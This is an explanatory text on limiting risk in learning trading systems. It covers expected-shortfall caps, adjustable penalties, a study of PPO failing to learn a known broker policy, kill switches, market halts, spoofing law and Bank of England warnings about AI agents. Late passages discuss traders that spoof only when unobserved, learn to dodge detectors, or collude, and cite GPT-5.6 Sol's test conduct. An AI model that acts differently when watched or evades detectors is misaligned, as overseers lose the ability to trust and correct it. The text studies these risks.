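The designer has to choose carefully which measure of loss to cap. Suppose a fund sells insurance contracts that earn 1 each in 97% of months and lose 30 each in the other 3%, an average gain of 0.07 per contract. If the fund is allowed at most a 5% chance of losing more than 50 in a month, it can sell any number of contracts, because it loses money in only 3% of months. In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001), Suleyman Basak and Alexander Shapiro similarly found that investors who limited only the probability of a large loss often took more risk, and lost more when a loss occurred.

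A better rule caps the *expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst 5% of months. For one contract this is

(3% × 30 − 2% × 1) / 5% = 17.6,

so a cap of 50 allows two contracts. But if the record doesn't include a bad month, the fund appears to gain 1 in even its worst months, and the cap has no effect. A cap on the number of contracts doesn't have this problem, because it requires no estimate of how likely a crash is.

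Learning systems often handle a cap by turning it back into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ. The learner maximises

return − λ(risk − limit),

and training raises λ while the risk is above the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, while the risk is below. The designer can then state the limit directly instead of guessing a weight.

Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei compared such methods at OpenAI in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), using simulated robots that had to do tasks without touching hazards too often. Learners without a constraint scored higher on the tasks but touched hazards far more often than the limit allowed. Learners with an adjustable penalty for touching hazards stayed close to the limit. A more elaborate method, designed to respect the limit throughout training, often failed because of errors in its approximations.

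The limit in these experiments applied to an average, which allows occasional extremes. A market maker limited to an average of 10 shares could hold none on nine days and 100 on the tenth. During training, the learner also has to break the limit before λ rises. A firm that can't accept either risk should have a separate program reject any order that would take the holding above the limit, as Lejmi did. None of these methods protects against a risk that the designer didn't think to limit.

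### Starting from a known solution

Mathematicians have calculated the best policy for a few trading problems. A designer can start from such a policy and let the system learn only small corrections. Designers can also use these problems to test a learner whose reward is exactly right.

Wong and Campajola (2026) did both in *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, using a game about a broker. The broker takes orders from one client who has private information about future prices and from others who don't. It then trades in the open market to offset the shares it has taken on. Trading faster costs more but reduces the broker's exposure to price changes. An existing formula gives the best trading speed as a weighted sum of five quantities, including the broker's holding and the informed client's private signal.

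Wong and Campajola trained a program to play the broker with PPO, a widely used learning method. They derived the reward for each step from the broker's overall payoff and checked that the two agreed. The program could choose trading speeds between −100 and 100. They trained each version five times, for four million steps each time.

When only the informed client placed orders, a program with a simple neural network came close to the known policy, with a typical error of 5.5 in its trading speed. The results were much worse once the other clients also placed random orders:

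| Broker's policy | Average payoff | Typical error in speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known formula | 0.13 | 0 |
| Learned, simple network | −7.06 | 20.4 |
| Learned, network with memory | −39.19 | 31.3 |

The programs had access to everything the formula uses. When the researchers hid the informed client's holding and signal, the formula still earned 0.13 by estimating them from past orders, while the two learned policies lost more than 20 on average.

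The simple network was large enough to represent a good policy, but it could not learn one from the reward. When Wong and Campajola instead trained it to copy the correct actions, in the version without random orders, its error fell to about 2.

The problem seems to lie in the value function. With the simple network, it explained about 93% of the variation in payoffs across situations. But when Wong and Campajola used it to compare two trading speeds in the same situation, it identified the better one only 52% of the time, which is close to chance. This is probably because each decision covers only one five-thousandth of the game, so it affects the total payoff far less than later random events do.

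Shaping should have helped here because the researchers used the exact value of the best policy as the potential. This meant that, on average, each action brought an immediate penalty that grew with its distance from the formula's action. The average payoff rose by 1.57, but the 95% interval ran from −5.00 to 8.14, so the rise could easily be chance. The shaped rewards also varied about 75% more from step to step, which may have hidden the extra information.

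Even a change that leaves the objective the same can affect what the program learns. Multiplying every reward by 100 doesn't change which policy is best, but it lowered the average payoff by 29, with a drop in all five runs.

A correct objective therefore does not guarantee correct behaviour. The program scored badly on its own reward, so this was not reward hacking. A developer who saw only the poor results might still blame the reward and change it, introducing a second fault.

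Wong and Campajola then froze the known policy and trained a program to add a correction to it after trading costs changed. When costs halved, the correction raised the payoff from 0.296 to 0.302, closing 2.22% of the gap to the best possible payoff of 0.530. The improvement was small but appeared in all five runs. The program stayed close to the policy it started from, changing the trading speed by at most 1.41. The correction produced no reliable gain when costs stayed the same or rose by half.

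Programs that started from the formula avoided the large losses of those that learned from nothing, which is the best argument for this approach. But someone who knew the new cost could recalculate the formula and close the whole gap. A learned correction is useful only when the change is unknown or too complicated to solve, and then there may be no benchmark to check it against. The study also tested only one learning method, and others might do better.

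### Limits that the system does not control

Firms and exchanges also use limits that don't depend on the system's objective. A loss limit stops a trading program after it loses a set amount, and a kill switch lets a person or another program cancel the trading program's orders at once. Market halts stop everyone's trading after a large price move.

On 1 August 2012, a software error made a program at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, send out many unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC found in 2013 that Knight had lacked adequate controls on orders leaving its systems. Knight needed a limit on the program's total position. The program was not a learning system, but such a limit would have worked just as well against one.

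Loss limits work poorly when losses arrive all at once. A fund that has sold crash insurance can go from a small gain to ruin before a 2% loss limit takes effect. A kill switch would stop new trades, but the fund would still owe money on contracts it had already sold. A loss limit can also cause harm if it forces a sale into a falling market, as happened to the large fund in the invented example about Flo.

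Market halts can have a similar side effect. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index moved by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7%. After the first halt, investors had a reason to sell before the second one stopped them from selling. On 7 January the index reached the second limit within minutes of reopening, and regulators suspended the rule that night, after four trading days. US exchanges set their limits further apart, at 7%, 13% and 20%. The market reached the first limit four times in March 2020, and trading resumed each time without reaching the second.

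### Manipulation law and intent

Conduct rules are another outside limit, but many depend on the trader's intent. The US ban on spoofing in futures markets, for example, applies only to traders who place orders they already intend to cancel. Intent matters because honest traders also cancel most of their orders. A market maker has to withdraw its old prices whenever the market moves, so a high cancellation rate is weak evidence of spoofing by itself.

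In 2015 Michael Coscia became the first person convicted under this ban. The programmer of his trading software testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". Byrd's learning trader would leave no such evidence, because its designer asked only for profit and the program contained only estimates of what each action would earn.

A prosecutor might argue that a policy that nearly always cancels its bids has an intention in every relevant sense. But the law punishes people and firms, so the prosecutor would still have to connect that intention to one of them. The case would be easier to prove if the developers had seen the spoofing in tests and used the system anyway.

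Legislators can avoid part of the problem if they define manipulation by its effects. Under the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, and the British version of it, placing orders can count as manipulation if they are likely to give misleading signals about supply or demand. Regulators can impose civil penalties without proving intent. Deciding what is "misleading" is then difficult, because a court has to distinguish a false signal from an honest order that the trader later withdrew.

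Regulators can also punish a firm for failing to control its system. The SEC had to show only that Knight's safeguards were inadequate, not that the firm had intended to send its orders. Hall similarly argues that managers, who often rely on a simplified explanation of how a neural network behaves, are responsible if the network departs from that explanation and causes harm, because the firm could have chosen a simpler model.

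### Training on the rule book

In his 2024 speech, Hall also suggested building conduct rules into training. He took the idea from work Anthropic published in 2022, in which a language model judged its own answers against a written set of principles, called a constitution, and learned from the results. Regulators or exchanges could require a trading system to use their rule book in the same way.

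Hall was unsure whether this needed to be compulsory, since managers must already make sure their programs comply. He expected each firm to adapt the rules to its own model, update the training whenever the model's behaviour diverged from what the regulator intended, and repeat the training so that its effect didn't fade.

The method suits language models, which can read a rule and reason about whether an order would break it. A network that turns prices directly into orders can't do this. Its designer would have to translate the rule into a penalty or a detector, and the system could then learn to avoid triggering the detector without giving up the behaviour.

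GPT-5.6 Sol's conduct in the UK AI Security Institute's tests showed that reading the rules is not enough to make a model follow them. Hall therefore wanted tests of whether a system values compliance itself or only avoids getting caught. One such test would run the same trader in two simulated markets that differ only in whether somebody appears to be watching. If the trader never spoofs when it appears to be watched but spoofs on 8% of days when it does not, it has learned to avoid detection. The comparison would fail if the trader recognised both markets as tests.

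He also proposed stress tests that search for market conditions in which a system would make a shock worse. Firms would have to repeat these tests because a system that keeps learning can change after passing, especially if other traders' systems influence what it learns.

### The Bank of England's concerns in 2026

In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in *Agents of change* that trading firms still used AI agents, which can carry out a series of actions by themselves, mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly (Breeden, 2026). She warned that agents might amplify volatility if they responded in similar ways to the same events, especially if their objectives drifted from their original goals or from those of public policy.

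One of two possible remedies that Breeden raised as research questions was to include public policy goals in an agent's objective. For Flo, this might mean reducing its reward when its orders push a falling price down further. But a trader who sells because of real bad news also pushes the price down, and that makes the price more accurate. To tell these two kinds of selling apart, the designer would need to know the fair price. In practice, the designer would have to use an estimate, which is another proxy.

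The other question was whether markets need a kill switch that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Existing halts respond to price moves, whatever the cause. A switch aimed at AI agents would require the authorities to know which orders came from them, and to act before the damage was done. Breeden thought it was probably unrealistic to rely on a person to check every action an agent takes. The Bank, Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements are experimenting with simulated markets to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

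Hall returned to the subject on 11 November in a speech called *Principals and Agents*, given at a workshop on quantitative finance, according to the Bank of England's *Speeches* feed. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports Hall's warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. Hall had presented similar dangers as a thought experiment two and a half years earlier.

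Two weeks later, the Financial Policy Committee, of which Hall is a member, discussed how to control AI agents. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), which sets out the Committee's views, notes that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to align and control both individual agents and groups of them. It connects these developments mainly with cyber attacks and operational failures. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) adds that the Committee considered how markets could be affected when many agents respond to similar information or interact across firms.

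Limits on individual firms offer little protection when many trading agents react to the same signal. Suppose 50 firms each use an agent that can sell at most 1% of a share's normal daily volume in an hour. One firm's sales would hardly move the price, but if all 50 agents react to the same signal and sell up to their limits, they sell half a day's normal volume in that hour.
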